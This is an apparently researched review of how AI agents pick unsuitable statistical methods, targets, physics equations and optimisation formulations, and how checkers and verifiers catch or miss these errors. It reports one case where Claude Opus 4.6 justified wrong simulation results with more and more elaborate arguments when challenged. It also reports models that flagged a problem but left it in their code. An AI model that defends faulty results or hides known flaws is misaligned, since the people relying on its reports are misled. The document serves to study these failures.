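Plausibility checks can catch accidental errors because these have some chance of producing an odd value, but someone who alters data on purpose can choose a value that passes. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) imitates hidden corruption by moving a number by 20 to 60% while keeping its format. A change of 20% turns a weight of 70 kg into 84, which no sensible range test would reject. Tighter limits only narrow the attacker's choice, and an attacker who can edit the record may also be able to change its date or the second copy used for comparison. The defence is to authenticate the source with a digital signature, a code that the clinic's system computes from the record with a secret key. The agent's software can verify the signature before it uses the record. Without the key, an attacker who changes the 70 to 84 can't produce a valid signature for the new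 record. A valid signature shows that the record came from the holder of the key and hasn't been changed since, but the other checks remain necessary because the clinic may have weighed the patient incorrectly.

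## Choosing an unsuitable method

An agent with the right question and accurate data can still choose the wrong calculation. Suppose a clinic measures a substance in the blood of four patients and gets 10, 20, 30 and 40 before a treatment, then 11, 22, 31 and 42 after it, with the patients in the same order. The clinic asks an agent whether the treatment changed the level.

A paired t-test looks at each patient's change. The changes are 1, 2, 1 and 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.577, so

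t = 1.5 ÷ (0.577 ÷ √4) ≈ 5.2,

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.014. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the treatment made no difference, and researchers customarily report an effect when it is below 0.05. An unpaired t-test ignores which values belong to the same patient. It compares the two averages, 25 and 26.5, with the spread of about 13 within each group, and gives t = 0.16 and p ≈ 0.88. After the first test the agent would report an effect, and after the second it would report no evidence of one.

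The software computes both tests correctly, but only the paired test suits these data. The unpaired test assumes that the two sets of values are independent, so it treats the large differences between patients as noise that could hide a change. If the eight values came from eight different patients, the unpaired test would be suitable. The paired result would then depend on the arbitrary order of the rows. Reversing the second column would reduce the paired t from 5.2 to 0.12 and leave the unpaired t unchanged.

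The software can't determine from the two columns which situation applies, so it runs either test without a warning. Whether a method is suitable depends on the question, how the data arose and what the method assumes. The agent has to know all three, and a mistake about any of them usually produces an error that the software doesn't report.

### When a different choice is an error

The paired t-test assumes that the changes roughly follow a normal distribution, and four changes are too few to check this. A cautious statistician might prefer the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses only the direction and rank order of the changes. With four patients, the smallest p-value this test can give is 2 × (½)⁴ = 0.125, even when every value rises. Two competent statisticians could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same data without either making a mistake.

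A reasonable rule is to call a choice of method an error if the method contradicts a known fact about the data, answers a question other than the one asked, or relies on an assumption that fails badly enough to change the conclusion. The unpaired test contradicts the fact that the same patients were measured twice. If experts who know the same facts would choose different methods, as they might on some of the spreadsheet tasks by Poeltl and colleagues, the choice is a judgment that the agent should disclose.

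Experts can also disagree about which choices are defensible. In *Neurodata Without Boredom*, Zhang and Branson (2026) asked agents to convert recordings of mouse brain activity from eight published studies into a common format. A simple program called a decoder then learned to predict the animals' behaviour from the converted recordings. The agents had to decide which trials and neurons to keep, how finely to divide time, and how to derive variables from the raw signals.

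Claude Code (with Opus 4.6) and Codex (with GPT-5.4) each attempted every dataset three times. All 48 runs produced a working decoder, but only 11 matched the researchers' reference solution on every outcome measure. These measures were imperfect. One agent divided time so coarsely that it erased much of the fine structure in the brain activity, yet its decoder scored higher than the reference. The comparison could also penalise harmless choices, such as recording a variable in seconds when the reference used minutes.

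Two people rated 1,236 decisions by hand. They agreed on whether a decision was acceptable in 90% of cases, but most decisions were plainly fine. Of the 218 decisions that at least one rater faulted, both faulted only 95, or 44%. A published rate of method errors can therefore depend a good deal on who rates the decisions.

Agents discarded the wrong trials, picked unsuitable time intervals, or guessed what a variable meant from its name. Few of their mistakes were failures to run the code. The same agent's grade also varied across its three runs, by at least one level on more than 20% of the subtasks and by three levels on about 5%. Three levels is the difference between a match with the reference and an incorrect solution.

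### Choosing a statistical test

*Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) measured whether agents choose a test that gives a valid p-value. Its benchmark, P-Bench, has 425 tasks drawn from economics papers, cancer research and biostatistics courses. Each task supplies a research question, a dataset and a description of the data, but doesn't name a method. The agent analyses the data in R, a statistics language, then reports a p-value and decides whether there is an effect.

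One task is to determine whether tumours with more mutations have a higher or lower share of cancer cells in the sample. A few extreme points dominate the data. GPT-5.4 identified them but still ran a linear regression and reported a highly significant association. With Spearman's test, which limits the influence of extreme points by using ranks, the association is not significant.

P-Bench has two scores. The first requires only the right decision at the 0.05 threshold. The second also requires a p-value close to the reference. To measure closeness, P-Bench converts both p-values to z-scores (the number of standard deviations from zero at which a normal distribution gives that p-value), which must differ by less than 0.5. If the reference p-value is 0.03, the agent passes with anything from about 0.008 to 0.05.

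The table gives the percentage of single attempts that passed. Fisher-R1-14B is Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B after further training by Miao and colleagues.

| Language model | Easy tasks, right decision | Easy tasks, p-value also close | Hard tasks, right decision | Hard tasks, p-value also close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9 | 64.7 | 58.3 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9 | 54.2 | 46.8 | 26.3 |
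| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | 78.5 | 41.4 | 51.5 | 23.7 |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4 | 64.2 | 65.8 | 33.0 |

Guessing would give the right decision half the time, so 58.3% on the hard tasks is poor. DeepSeek's 46.8% is probably below half because unreadable answers counted as wrong. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and today's best models may do better.

The stricter score probably understates how often agents choose a defensible test, because it accepts only results close to one reference analysis. In the blood example, an agent that used the signed-rank test would fail on both scores if the reference had used the paired t-test. Some hard tasks also contain planted data faults, so a wrong p-value doesn't always mean the agent chose an unsuitable method.

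Training helped. Miao and colleagues generated 8,642 tasks by simulation, so each had a known answer. The model first imitated worked analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then practised on the tasks and received a reward based mostly on how close its p-value was to the correct one. They didn't reward the choice of method, because several methods may be defensible.

Training reduced both operational failures and method errors in a smaller version, Fisher-R1-7B. Across 425 tasks, operational failures fell from 185 to 36, and choices of the wrong method fell from 50 to 29. If the two categories don't overlap, method errors fell from 21% to 7% of the runs without an operational failure, so the model got better at choosing methods as well as at finishing the analysis.

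The trained model still failed 213 tasks under the stricter scoring. Miao and colleagues attribute 78 of these failures to the statistical model or study design, including the 29 wrong methods, and 65 to how faulty data was handled. They found no case of a wrong p-value when the sample, the quantity to estimate and the method's settings were right.

### Predicting the wrong quantity

A predictive model can be accurate and still estimate something other than what the decision requires. For example, child-welfare hotline workers deciding which reports to investigate need to know how likely a child is to be reported again if nobody intervenes. Suppose that, among 200 similar children, workers investigated and helped 100 and closed the other 100 cases without helping. Within six months, 10 of the children who were helped and 40 of the others were reported again. A model trained on all 200 predicts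 a risk of 25%, but the risk without help is 40%. If the agency uses the lower figure, it could turn away the children who benefit most from help.

Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether language models avoid this mistake. They asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for child welfare, healthcare and job training. In all three settings, the useful quantity was the expected outcome without intervention. Accepted solutions included training only on people who had received no intervention, and including the past decision as a variable and setting it to "no intervention" when predicting.

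The table shows how often the code estimated the right quantity. The older group has six models, tested in August 2026, and the newer group has five, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

| What the prompt contained | Models | Child welfare (%) | Healthcare (%) | Job training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General background | Older | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| General background | Newer | 23 | 2 | 78 |
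| How intervention affects outcomes, and when the predictions will be used | Older | 51 | 57 | 51 |
| How intervention affects outcomes, and when the predictions will be used | Newer | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| The target, the assumption and the procedure | Both | 99–100 | 100 | 99–100 |

The newer models used the right method when they were given a plain description of the setting. Without that description, they often mentioned the problem but left it in the code, as they did in 57% of their child-welfare answers and 40% of their healthcare answers. Many of these answers included an explicit warning that the predictions reflected past decisions, so a careful reader could notice the error. The high score for job training may reflect familiarity with the dataset, which economists have studied for decades.

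This failure was partly a misreading, because the first prompt never stated the target. But the data description showed that past interventions varied, and one would expect a human analyst to ask what the predictions were for.

Even with the right procedure, the 40% applies to the children who received help only if the recorded facts capture every relevant difference between them and the others. If workers investigated some children because of worrying details they never wrote down, the true risk for those children would be higher. When the prompt told the newer models to train on untreated cases, only 21% of their answers mentioned any assumption of this kind.

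Zhang and Coston judged the code without running it, and a language model did most of the scoring. Its verdict on whether the code estimated the right quantity matched that of one of the two researchers for 104 of 105 answers from the newer models.

### Physics that does not apply

A physical simulation solves whatever equations it is given, even ones that don't apply to the situation. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes a beginner who used GPT and Claude models to simulate a furnace in which methane gas deposits graphene, a single layer of carbon, on copper foil. The gas enters at 300 kelvin and heats to 1,273 kelvin, so its density falls to about a quarter of its initial value. GPT's first attempt to combine heat and flow used the Boussinesq approximation, which is valid only for small changes in density.

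Working without guidance from the literature, both assistants also used a transport equation for gas of constant density. The resulting error appears even in a simplified case, a steady flow through a straight tube with no reaction or diffusion. Let ρ be the density of the gas, u its speed and Y the share of methane in it. Both ρu and ρuY are constant along the tube, so Y stays the same. The constant-density equation keeps uY constant instead. When the hot gas speeds up fourfold, the equation makes Y fall to a quarter, although nothing has consumed any methane.

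In the actual simulation, diffusion smoothed out most of this effect and left a dip of less than 1%. The dip looked like plausible chemistry because it appeared around the foil, where a real reaction would use up methane. A workaround that effectively removed the flow term made the error worse, and the methane fell to about 27% of its starting level, but this result also looked plausible.

Questioning the assistant didn't reliably expose such errors. In a later stage, Claude Opus 4.6 omitted the factor that slows graphene growth as the foil fills up. After restoring it, Claude inverted the gas density, and the calculated coverage reached 98.5% within half a second, about 200 times too fast. Over three revisions, Claude justified the results by comparing the speeds of reaction and transport, and its arguments became more elaborate when the operator challenged them. A line-by-line audit eventually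 found the errors. The study involved one beginner and one furnace, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how often.

In *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices*, Castro, Schuchert and colleagues (2026) wrote a detailed guide from which an agent could build a simulation of a device that converts carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide. They then planted one defect in each of four copies of the guide and gave each copy to Claude Opus 4.8.

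| Planted defect | What happened |
|---|---|
| A reversed sign at a boundary | The simulation failed, and the agent found the cause |
| A missing term in a conservation law | The agent found it after a hint from the operator |
| A missing correction for diffusion through porous material | The agent never found it |
| An inconsistent unit | The agent noticed values thirty times too high and found the cause |

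The agent found a defect unaided when the guide contradicted itself. For example, the reversed sign conflicted with an equation elsewhere in the guide. The guide left the missing correction out of every equation and example, however, so nothing in it conflicted with the omission.

Fitting the simulation to measurements then hid the missing correction. The agent adjusted some unknown parameters until the simulated current matched the experiment. If a result depends on a × b and b is twice its true value, the fit can halve a and still match the data. The fitted reaction parameter was 41% lower than in the other builds, but the curve still reproduced the measurements. Castro and colleagues recommend comparing such a simulation with an independent one, a known limiting case or measurements not used in the fit.

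Park and colleagues tested an agent on calculating how fast lithium ions spread through a battery liquid. The calculation requires removing any drift of the whole liquid, but the agent chose a software option that subtracts the average movement of the selected ions, which deletes part of the movement it was supposed to measure. Experts examined five scripts from the basic version of the agent, built on GPT-5-mini, and found silent errors in all five. An automated review passed only 1 of 100 scripts. The agent's instructions gave the right physical method, but the agent implemented it with the wrong option, so this is partly an error of formulation.

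### Checking assumptions before the run

The studies above suggest that making an agent test a method's assumptions before using it does little unless a failed test changes what happens next. GPT-5.4 detected the extreme points but ran the regression anyway, and the newer models in Zhang and Coston's tests often described a problem that their code did not address.

The training of Fisher-R1-7B is consistent with this. The model was first trained to imitate analyses that all included a step for checking assumptions. This stage lowered its stricter score on the easy tasks from 36.3% to 30.2%. The score rose to 65.7% only after practice with rewards. Imitation may have taught the model to go through the steps without teaching it how to act on them.

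A fixed rule can connect the check to an action. Park and colleagues told their agents to extend a simulation if the data fitted a straight line too poorly. In full runs where the fit fell just short, the agents extended the simulation three times, reported the weak result with a warning three times, and reported it without a warning once. Ordinary software could have enforced this rule every time.

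The check must also be one that the unsuitable method would fail. Chiang and He set a criterion for each stage in advance, and one was that methane must stay uniform when there is no reaction. The constant-density equation fails this test even though its results look plausible. Another criterion covered only the shape of the gas flow, so an inlet speed four times too high passed it and remained for 13 more prompts. In the blood example, a normality test on four changes would almost always pass, and it would not show whether the values came from the same patients. The clinic has to provide that information.

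Asking a second agent to review the choice is a weak substitute. Zhang and Branson gave agents the paper, the published code and the task, and asked them to rate the same decisions as the human raters. Of the 159 decisions that the first human rater had faulted, the Claude judge caught 45 and the Codex judge caught 89. The Claude judge also raised 87 false alarms, and the Codex judge 234. When given the reference solution, the Claude judge caught 114 and the Codex judge 137, but both still raised many false alarms.

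### Approved methods

An organisation can restrict an agent to a list of methods that experts have approved, but the agent still has to pick the right one. *StatABench* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a menu of 35 statistical functions and 404 questions on 18 topics. The best model, GPT-5.1, answered 68.6% correctly. Every model did worse on questions that required the functions than on questions about statistical principles. A typical mistake was calling the function for detecting outliers when the task required a test of whether two groups have equal variance.

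Zhu and colleagues examined 38 questions that DeepSeek-V3 got wrong and Qwen2.5-72B got right. They classified 74% of DeepSeek's mistakes as statistical errors, such as choosing the wrong function or misinterpreting a p-value, and the rest as technical errors, such as formatting an input incorrectly. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and the team had rewritten many questions that two older models could answer. The published results don't show how the models would have done without the menu, so they show its limits but provide little evidence of its benefit.

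Restricting the agent to one written procedure works much better when the task is known in advance. Castro and colleagues revised their guide repeatedly and then obtained nine nearly identical simulations, six without human help. The three supervised simulations differed from an independent commercial simulation by an average of 0.7% of the peak current. In Chiang and He's study, four explicit instructions from the literature, including the correct transport equation, cut the prompts for the last stage from 23 to 2 with GPT and from 11 to 4 with Claude. Park and colleagues had a stronger model mark the relevant parts of the software manual, and the pass rate for the lithium scripts rose from 1% to 66%.

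Relying on a list or guide moves the responsibility for choosing a method to whoever writes it. An agent that follows a guide will reproduce its mistakes, such as the porosity correction that was missing from every equation. A list or guide also doesn't help with requests its writers didn't foresee. A useful entry would state when its method applies. The entry for the paired t-test, for example, could require a patient identifier for each value and block the test if any are missing.

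### Reporting several defensible results

When experts would disagree about which method to use, the agent can run several and report the range of results. For the four patients, it could report that every value rose, by 1.5 on average, and that the p-value is 0.014 with the paired t-test and 0.125 with the signed-rank test. The clinic would then know that the strength of the statistical evidence depends on an assumption it can't check with only four patients.

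Zhang and Coston cite work by Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) in which AI analysts reached different conclusions although they had the same data, hypothesis and quantity to estimate. Changing the language model or the analyst's assigned persona shifted the conclusions, even among analyses that passed a review of their methods. A single run therefore does not show all of the uncertainty.

The range is informative only if it excludes unsuitable methods. Including the unpaired test's 0.88 would wrongly make the evidence look weaker. Agreement between runs can also mislead, because the runs may share a cause of error. All five lithium scripts contained silent errors, and five of six early builds by Castro and colleagues had the same wrong sign because the guide was unclear. Deliberately varying the method is more useful than asking the same agent again. None of these studies measured whether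 people make better decisions when they see the range.

### Model-risk management in banks

Banks have long dealt with calculations that are correct but unsuitable. They keep an inventory of the quantitative models they use, such as equations that predict whether a borrower will default. Before a bank first uses a model, people with enough independence and expertise validate it by examining whether its design and assumptions make sense and comparing its output with real outcomes. The bank then monitors the model, because one that worked for last year's customers may not work for this year's.

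The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that even a sound model carries high risk if someone misuses it. For example, an agent that applied a mortgage model to credit-card customers would be misusing it. The guidance, issued jointly with two other banking agencies on 17 April, replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. It is mainly meant for banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets, and it sets no enforceable requirements.

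An inventory could help prevent that mistake if each entry recorded the intended use and the agent's software checked it. It offers less protection when an agent writes a new analysis for every request, because each analysis runs as soon as it is written and isn't in the inventory. Comparing predictions with outcomes can also miss the mistake. The child-welfare model that predicts 25% would match the recorded outcomes, and only the review of its design would reveal that those outcomes answer a different question.

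The guidance explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as new and rapidly evolving, and refers banks to their own risk management for these systems. It still covers a conventional credit model that an agent runs, but not the agent that chose the model. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three agencies, wrote in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including agents. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) adapts inventory, validation and monitoring to agents, but its numbers are illustrative and it leaves calibration against real deployments as an open problem.

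## Writing the problem down incorrectly for the solver

An agent that has chosen a suitable method still has to write the problem in a form the tool can run. Suppose a workshop has 10 hours to divide between two products. The first earns 3 per hour but needs a machine that is free for only 6 hours, and the second earns 2 per hour. If x and y are the hours spent on each, the agent should give the solver this problem:

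maximise 3x + 2y, subject to x + y ≤ 10, x ≤ 6 and x, y ≥ 0.

This is a linear programme, an optimisation problem whose goal (the objective) and limits (the constraints) are all weighted sums of the variables. The best plan is x = 6 and y = 4, which earns 26. If the agent leaves out x ≤ 6, the solver gives all 10 hours to the first product and reports 30. It correctly labels both results "optimal", because each is the best solution to the problem it received. The workshop can't carry out the second plan, even though it appears to earn more.

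Some formulation errors don't change the answer at first. If the first product earned 2 per hour and the second earned 3, the best plan would be to spend all 10 hours on the second, which earns 30 with or without the constraint x ≤ 6. Anyone who compared this result with the correct one would approve the faulty programme. The error would affect the answer only when prices changed and the first product became more profitable.

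### Simulations that run but solve another problem

*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often language models make such errors in physical simulations. Its benchmark, MooseBench, has 220 requests on subjects such as heat conduction, flow through porous rock and the deformation of solids. Each request describes the equations, coefficients, geometry and boundary conditions, so the language model doesn't have to choose the physics, which the assistants had to do for the graphene furnace. It only has to write an input file for MOOSE, an open-source simulation program. An expert wrote a reference file for every request.

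An incomplete MOOSE file is often still a valid one, which makes omissions easy to miss. The file lists the terms of an equation one by one, and the program looks for the solution that makes their sum zero. In an example adapted from Song and colleagues, water seeps through a block of rock, with the pressure p held at 1,000,000 pascals on the left side and at zero on the right. The equation is

−∇·((K/μ)∇p) = 0,

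where K is the permeability of the rock and μ is the viscosity of the water. It states that as much water leaves each point as enters it. The file needs one entry for this term and one for each fixed pressure. MOOSE treats any side without an entry as sealed, which is correct for the top and bottom. If the agent forgets the entry for the right side, MOOSE seals that side too. The simulation then finishes normally with a pressure of 1,000,000 pascals everywhere and no flow at all.

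The table shows how many of the 220 files ran and how many of those violated the expert reference. The first three models wrote the file directly from the request. The others first wrote down the specification they intended to implement.

| Language model | Files that ran | Violated the reference | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 145 | 59 (41%) | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 112 | 66 (59%) | 33 |
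| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91 | 55 (60%) | 30 |
| GPT-5.4, with specification | 132 | 75 (57%) | 39 |
| GPT-6 Luna, with specification | 110 | 73 (66%) | 29 |
| GPT-6 Sol, with specification | 143 | 97 (68%) | 37 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, with specification | 133 | 40 (30%) | 75 |

The team's checking software couldn't fully assess the remaining files. A file counted as running if MOOSE finished, started to solve before its first error, or reported no error within two seconds. Among the first three models' files that ran to completion, 39 to 56% still violated the reference. Wrong coefficients were the most common violation, followed by wrong boundary conditions.

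These rates come from a single attempt, and the GPT models had reasoning turned off. An agent that could reason, consult the manual and run its file would probably do better. But running the file would mostly help it fix errors that trigger an error message, which these violations don't.

Most violations changed the result considerably. For 98 of the requests, the team solved the first three models' files and measured the relative error, ‖u − u_ref‖ / ‖u_ref‖, where u lists the calculated values at fixed points and u_ref lists the reference values. A result of zero everywhere has an error of 1, and a result with the right size but the wrong sign has an error of 2. The 63 violating files whose results could be compared with the reference had a median error of 1.93, and 56 were off by more than 1%. The 48 files that passed every check had a median error of about 0.00004, and six were off by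 more than 1%. The two worst of those six had the right equations, but both they and their references divided the material too coarsely to capture a thin reaction layer.

### Reading the equations back from the file

The checking software, which Song and colleagues call a verifier, doesn't run the simulation or ask a language model for a judgment. It works in four steps:

1. It looks up each entry of the file in a table that gives the mathematical term the entry adds. It also finds the coefficient, which may stand elsewhere in the file.
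2. It puts the equations in a standard form. For example, two diffusion terms with coefficients 2 and 3 become one term with a coefficient of 5.
3. It pairs each term, boundary condition and starting value with its counterpart in the reference.
4. It marks each item as satisfied, violated or unresolved. Numbers must agree to within one part in a million.

In one heat problem, the verifier checked for a diffusion coefficient of 30 and found 1, so it marked the item as violated. The same file used a type of cooling condition that wasn't in the table, so the verifier marked that item as unresolved. A file passes only if every item is satisfied, so an item the verifier can't read also prevents a pass.

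To test the verifier, the team first rewrote the expert files in ways that leave the physics unchanged, such as renaming a variable or splitting one term into two. The verifier accepted all 962 rewrites, while a simpler program that compared the files entry by entry flagged 742 of them. The team then made 1,313 harmful changes, such as doubling a coefficient, deleting a term or reversing a sign. The verifier accepted none of these. It flagged 1,286 and marked nine as unresolved, and the other 18 left no equation that it could read.

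This is strong evidence that the verifier finds the kinds of error it was designed for. It doesn't check whether the simulation divides the material finely enough, uses the right coordinate system or converges. It also rejects a correct file that uses different units from the reference. The reference may also be wrong, since the team had to correct 38 terms in 34 of the 220 expert files.

### When the specification is wrong

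In ordinary use there is no expert file to compare with, but the agent can write its own reading of the request as a specification for the verifier to check the code against. If that reading is wrong, the check can lead the agent to break correct code. Suppose the agent's specification for the workshop omits x ≤ 6, but its code includes it. The verifier reports an extra constraint, the agent deletes it, and the answer changes from the correct 26 to 30.

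Song and colleagues found that this happens often. Seven language models each wrote a specification and a file, then revised the file once. In one condition, the researchers asked the model to review its own work against the request and the specification. In another, they gave it the verifier's report on how the file differed from the specification. They scored each revised file from 0 to 1 against the expert reference, by the weighted share of items it satisfied.

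Compared with self-review, the report raised the scores of GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3-32B by 0.024 each. It lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 by 0.037, GPT-5.4 mini by 0.018 and GPT-6 Luna by 0.048. The differences for the other two models could be due to chance. With GPT-5.4 mini, the report left 35 files worse than before. In 28 of these, the verifier correctly reported that the file didn't match the specification, the model edited the file to match, and the edit introduced a new violation of the expert reference.

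A test run would not have revealed the damage. More of GPT-5.4's files ran after the report than after self-review (143 versus 138), but their average score was lower.

The team then corrected the errors in the specifications step by step and repeated the revisions. The table gives the average scores.

| Language model and feedback | No errors corrected | One third | Two thirds | All correctable errors |
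|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, self-review | 0.815 | 0.818 | 0.817 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5.4, verifier's report | 0.778 | 0.818 | 0.843 | 0.864 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, self-review | 0.625 | 0.641 | 0.658 | 0.664 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, verifier's report | 0.607 | 0.666 | 0.699 | 0.711 |
| GPT-6 Luna, self-review | 0.763 | 0.772 | 0.777 | 0.780 |
| GPT-6 Luna, verifier's report | 0.715 | 0.751 | 0.776 | 0.792 |

Correcting the specification helped much more when the verifier made the comparison than when the models did. Both cases used the same corrected specification, so the extra gain came from the verifier finding mismatches that the models missed.

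A specification that is accurate on average can still do harm. GPT-5.4 wrote the most accurate specifications of the seven models, but the report still lowered its score. The effect probably depends on whether the specification or the code is more likely to be right where the two disagree. GPT-6 Luna's specifications scored 0.661 against the expert reference and its first files scored 0.759, so changing the files to match the specifications would tend to make them worse.

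The team used the expert files to correct the specifications, so the experiment shows how much a better specification helps but not how to get one. An agent could use the specification as the restatement that the user approves, because a missing machine limit is easier to spot in a short list than in a program.

### Right optimum, wrong formulation

Similar errors occur in optimisation, and the usual way of scoring language models misses some of them. Most benchmarks count a formulation as correct if the solver returns the known best value. In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had experts examine 6,292 formulations by 13 language models. Depending on the model, up to 31.1% of the formulations that gave the right best value were still wrong. The workshop with the reversed prices shows how this can happen.

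The team built a catalogue of 83 error types in four groups:

- **Objective errors** change the goal, for example by reversing a sign.
- **Variable errors** change what the solver may choose, for example by allowing 2.5 trucks.
- **Constraint errors** change a rule, for example from "exactly two" to "at most two".
- **Implementation errors** occur when the mathematics is right but the code differs from it, for example because a constraint never reaches the solver.

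Variable errors were the most common, with 1,126 cases, followed by implementation errors with 675, constraint errors with 571 and objective errors with 92.

OptArgus is a system of language-model agents for finding these errors. One agent chooses which of four specialists should examine a formulation, and each specialist covers one group of errors. The system then merges their findings and removes duplicates. Li and colleagues compared it with a single agent that had the same catalogue and underlying language model. On 484 correct formulations, the single agent raised a false alarm in 51.7% of cases and OptArgus in 14.7%. On 1,266 formulations with one planted error each, OptArgus's first diagnosis identified the right group in 76.7% of cases and the exact type in 40.3%, compared with 72.3% and 33.9% for the single agent.

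On the formulations written by language models, OptArgus reached an F1 score of 0.617, against 0.521 for the single agent. F1 is high only if a detector finds most of the errors and most of its alarms are justified. At 0.617, OptArgus can help a reviewer decide where to look, but it can't certify that a formulation is correct.

### Constraints that nobody states

Sometimes a formulation lacks a constraint because the user never mentioned it. *Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sending as much water as possible through a network of reservoirs. The description includes the capacity of each pipe but not the requirement that the water entering an intermediate reservoir equal the water leaving it. GPT-4o-mini left this constraint out. When the team asked it to name the type of problem first, it identified a maximum-flow problem and included the constraint.

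Opt-Verifier builds on this observation by checking both the structure of the formulation and the solution. One agent identifies the type of problem, the variant and the constraints that normally belong to it, and another writes the formulation. For the structure check, a third agent describes the finished formulation in the same terms without consulting the original list, and a fourth compares the two descriptions. For the solution check, one agent puts the solver's result into words, and another looks for absurdities, such as more water leaving a reservoir than entering it. A final agent revises the formulation.

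With GPT-4o-mini, Opt-Verifier raised the share of problems solved across five benchmarks from 32.7% to 64.3%. On the IndustryOR benchmark, removing the structure check lowered the share solved from 45% to 29%, while removing the solution check lowered it to 41%. On Mamo ComplexLP, the solution check mattered slightly more than the structure check. Liu and colleagues counted a problem as solved when the system found the optimal solution, so these gains may include some faulty formulations that happened to give the right result.

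Their direct test of the two checks is less convincing. They damaged each of 30 correct formulations in nine ways, producing 270 faulty ones. They report a precision of 83 to 93%, which seems to mean the share of rejected formulations that were faulty. Since 90% of the formulations were faulty, a check that rejected everything would have a precision of 90%. The structure check also compared each formulation with a correct list of constraints in this test. In ordinary use, it relies on a language model's reading of the problem, which can be wrong in the same way as the specifications for MooseBench.

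### Asking about concrete cases

A language model that can't judge a whole formulation may still be able to judge one concrete plan. *VERISIMPL* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues, 2026) uses the solver to produce such plans. For each constraint in a candidate program, the solver finds a plan that satisfies it with room to spare, one that just meets it and one that breaks it, while the other constraints still hold. The language model then decides from the user's description whether each plan is allowed. If it rejects a plan that satisfies the constraint or accepts one that breaks it, the constraint is probably wrong.

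In one example, a timber company can store 200,000 units, but the program divides this figure by 10,000 and sets the limit at 20. The solver therefore gives storing 21 units as an example of a forbidden plan. The language model detects the mistake because 21 units is well within the company's capacity.

To check the objective, the system shows the language model the program's best plan, hides one number, such as the total profit, and asks the model to calculate it. For the workshop, the model would receive x = 6 and y = 4 and calculate 3 × 6 + 2 × 4 = 26. If the program had counted the second product's earnings twice, it would give 34 for the same plan.

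The system generates up to ten programs for each problem and chooses the one that does best on these questions. Across four benchmarks, this raised average accuracy from 56.6% to 65.5% with GPT-4o and from 62.5% to 72.8% with DeepSeek-R1. Using only error messages to repair programs raised accuracy to 59.1% and 67.9%, respectively, so part of the gain came from such repairs.

The questions also help a user judge when to rely on an answer. Averaged across the four benchmarks, 91.5% of GPT-4o's programs that passed every question were correct, compared with 78.5% of DeepSeek-R1's. Only 34.2% of GPT-4o's correct programs and 23.0% of DeepSeek-R1's passed every question. The exact percentages are unreliable because the averages give a benchmark with only 17 problems the same weight as one with 269.

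Abdul Rahman and colleagues describe two ways a wrong program can pass. First, the language model can make the same mistake when writing the program and when judging the plans. In a problem about staff shifts, it misunderstood "start time" at both steps, so the program and the judgments agreed. Second, the program can omit a constraint. The system derives its questions from the constraints in the program, so if the workshop's program lacks x ≤ 6, no question tests that limit directly. The language model might still notice the error if the solver happened to propose x = 10 and y = 0 while testing the limit on total hours.

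### Searching with a learned score

When an agent gets no error message, asking it to reconsider its work often achieves little. In *SemOPT*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model three chances to reflect on its failed programs for the IndustryOR benchmark. The model corrected 66.7% of those that didn't run or had no feasible solution, but only 21.4% of those that ran and gave a wrong answer.

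They therefore trained a second language model to score how well a program fits the description. The training examples were pairs of programs for the same problem, one right and one wrong, and both ran without errors. If R is the score, the training minimises

−log σ(R(right) − R(wrong)),

where σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The result is small when the right program scores much higher than the wrong one. The team sorted the sampled programs mainly by whether they reached the known best value, so some of the "right" examples may have been faulty. It also damaged correct programs on purpose to get more wrong examples.

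SemOPT accepts the agent's first program if its score is high enough. Otherwise it searches for a better one in three stages: the overall approach, the mathematics and the code. Each finished program's score also counts towards the choices that led to it. If all the programs that allow fractions of a truck score badly, the search goes back and tries whole numbers instead of adjusting the code.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the three hardest benchmarks. GPT-4.1 Nano wrote the programs in every row except the last, where some competing methods used their own models.

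| Approach | IndustryOR | ComplexLP | ComplexOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.6 | 41.4 | 44.4 |
| Several attempts, learned score picks one | 52.4 | 50.5 | 44.4 |
| Three-stage search with a general language model as judge | 59.5 | 78.4 | 61.1 |
| Three-stage search with the learned score (SemOPT) | 64.3 | 82.9 | 66.7 |
| Best rival on each benchmark | 59.5 | 80.2 | 63.0 |

Most of the improvement came from the search, and the learned score added about 5 points. Zhou and colleagues report an average gain of 7.6 points over the best competing method, counting a problem as solved if any of the programs SemOPT generated was right. A user needs one answer, and the gain for the answer SemOPT selects is 2.7 to 4.8 points. The percentages for IndustryOR are consistent with a test set of 42 problems, in which 4.8 points would be two problems.

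The learned score is also unreliable. Given one right and one wrong program, it would rank the right one higher about 74 to 83% of the time, depending on the benchmark, compared with 60 to 70% for GPT-4.1 Nano. A separate test on 100 linear programs compared the formulations themselves with correct ones, and SemOPT still did better than the strongest competing method.

The gains for Opt-Verifier, VeriSimpl and SemOPT were all measured on language models that are small or now old. Current models make fewer mistakes on these textbook-like problems, so the same systems would probably improve their results less. MooseBench suggests that newer models still make many formulation errors in specialised software, at least when they write the input file in one attempt without reasoning.

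### Checks that repeat the same mistake

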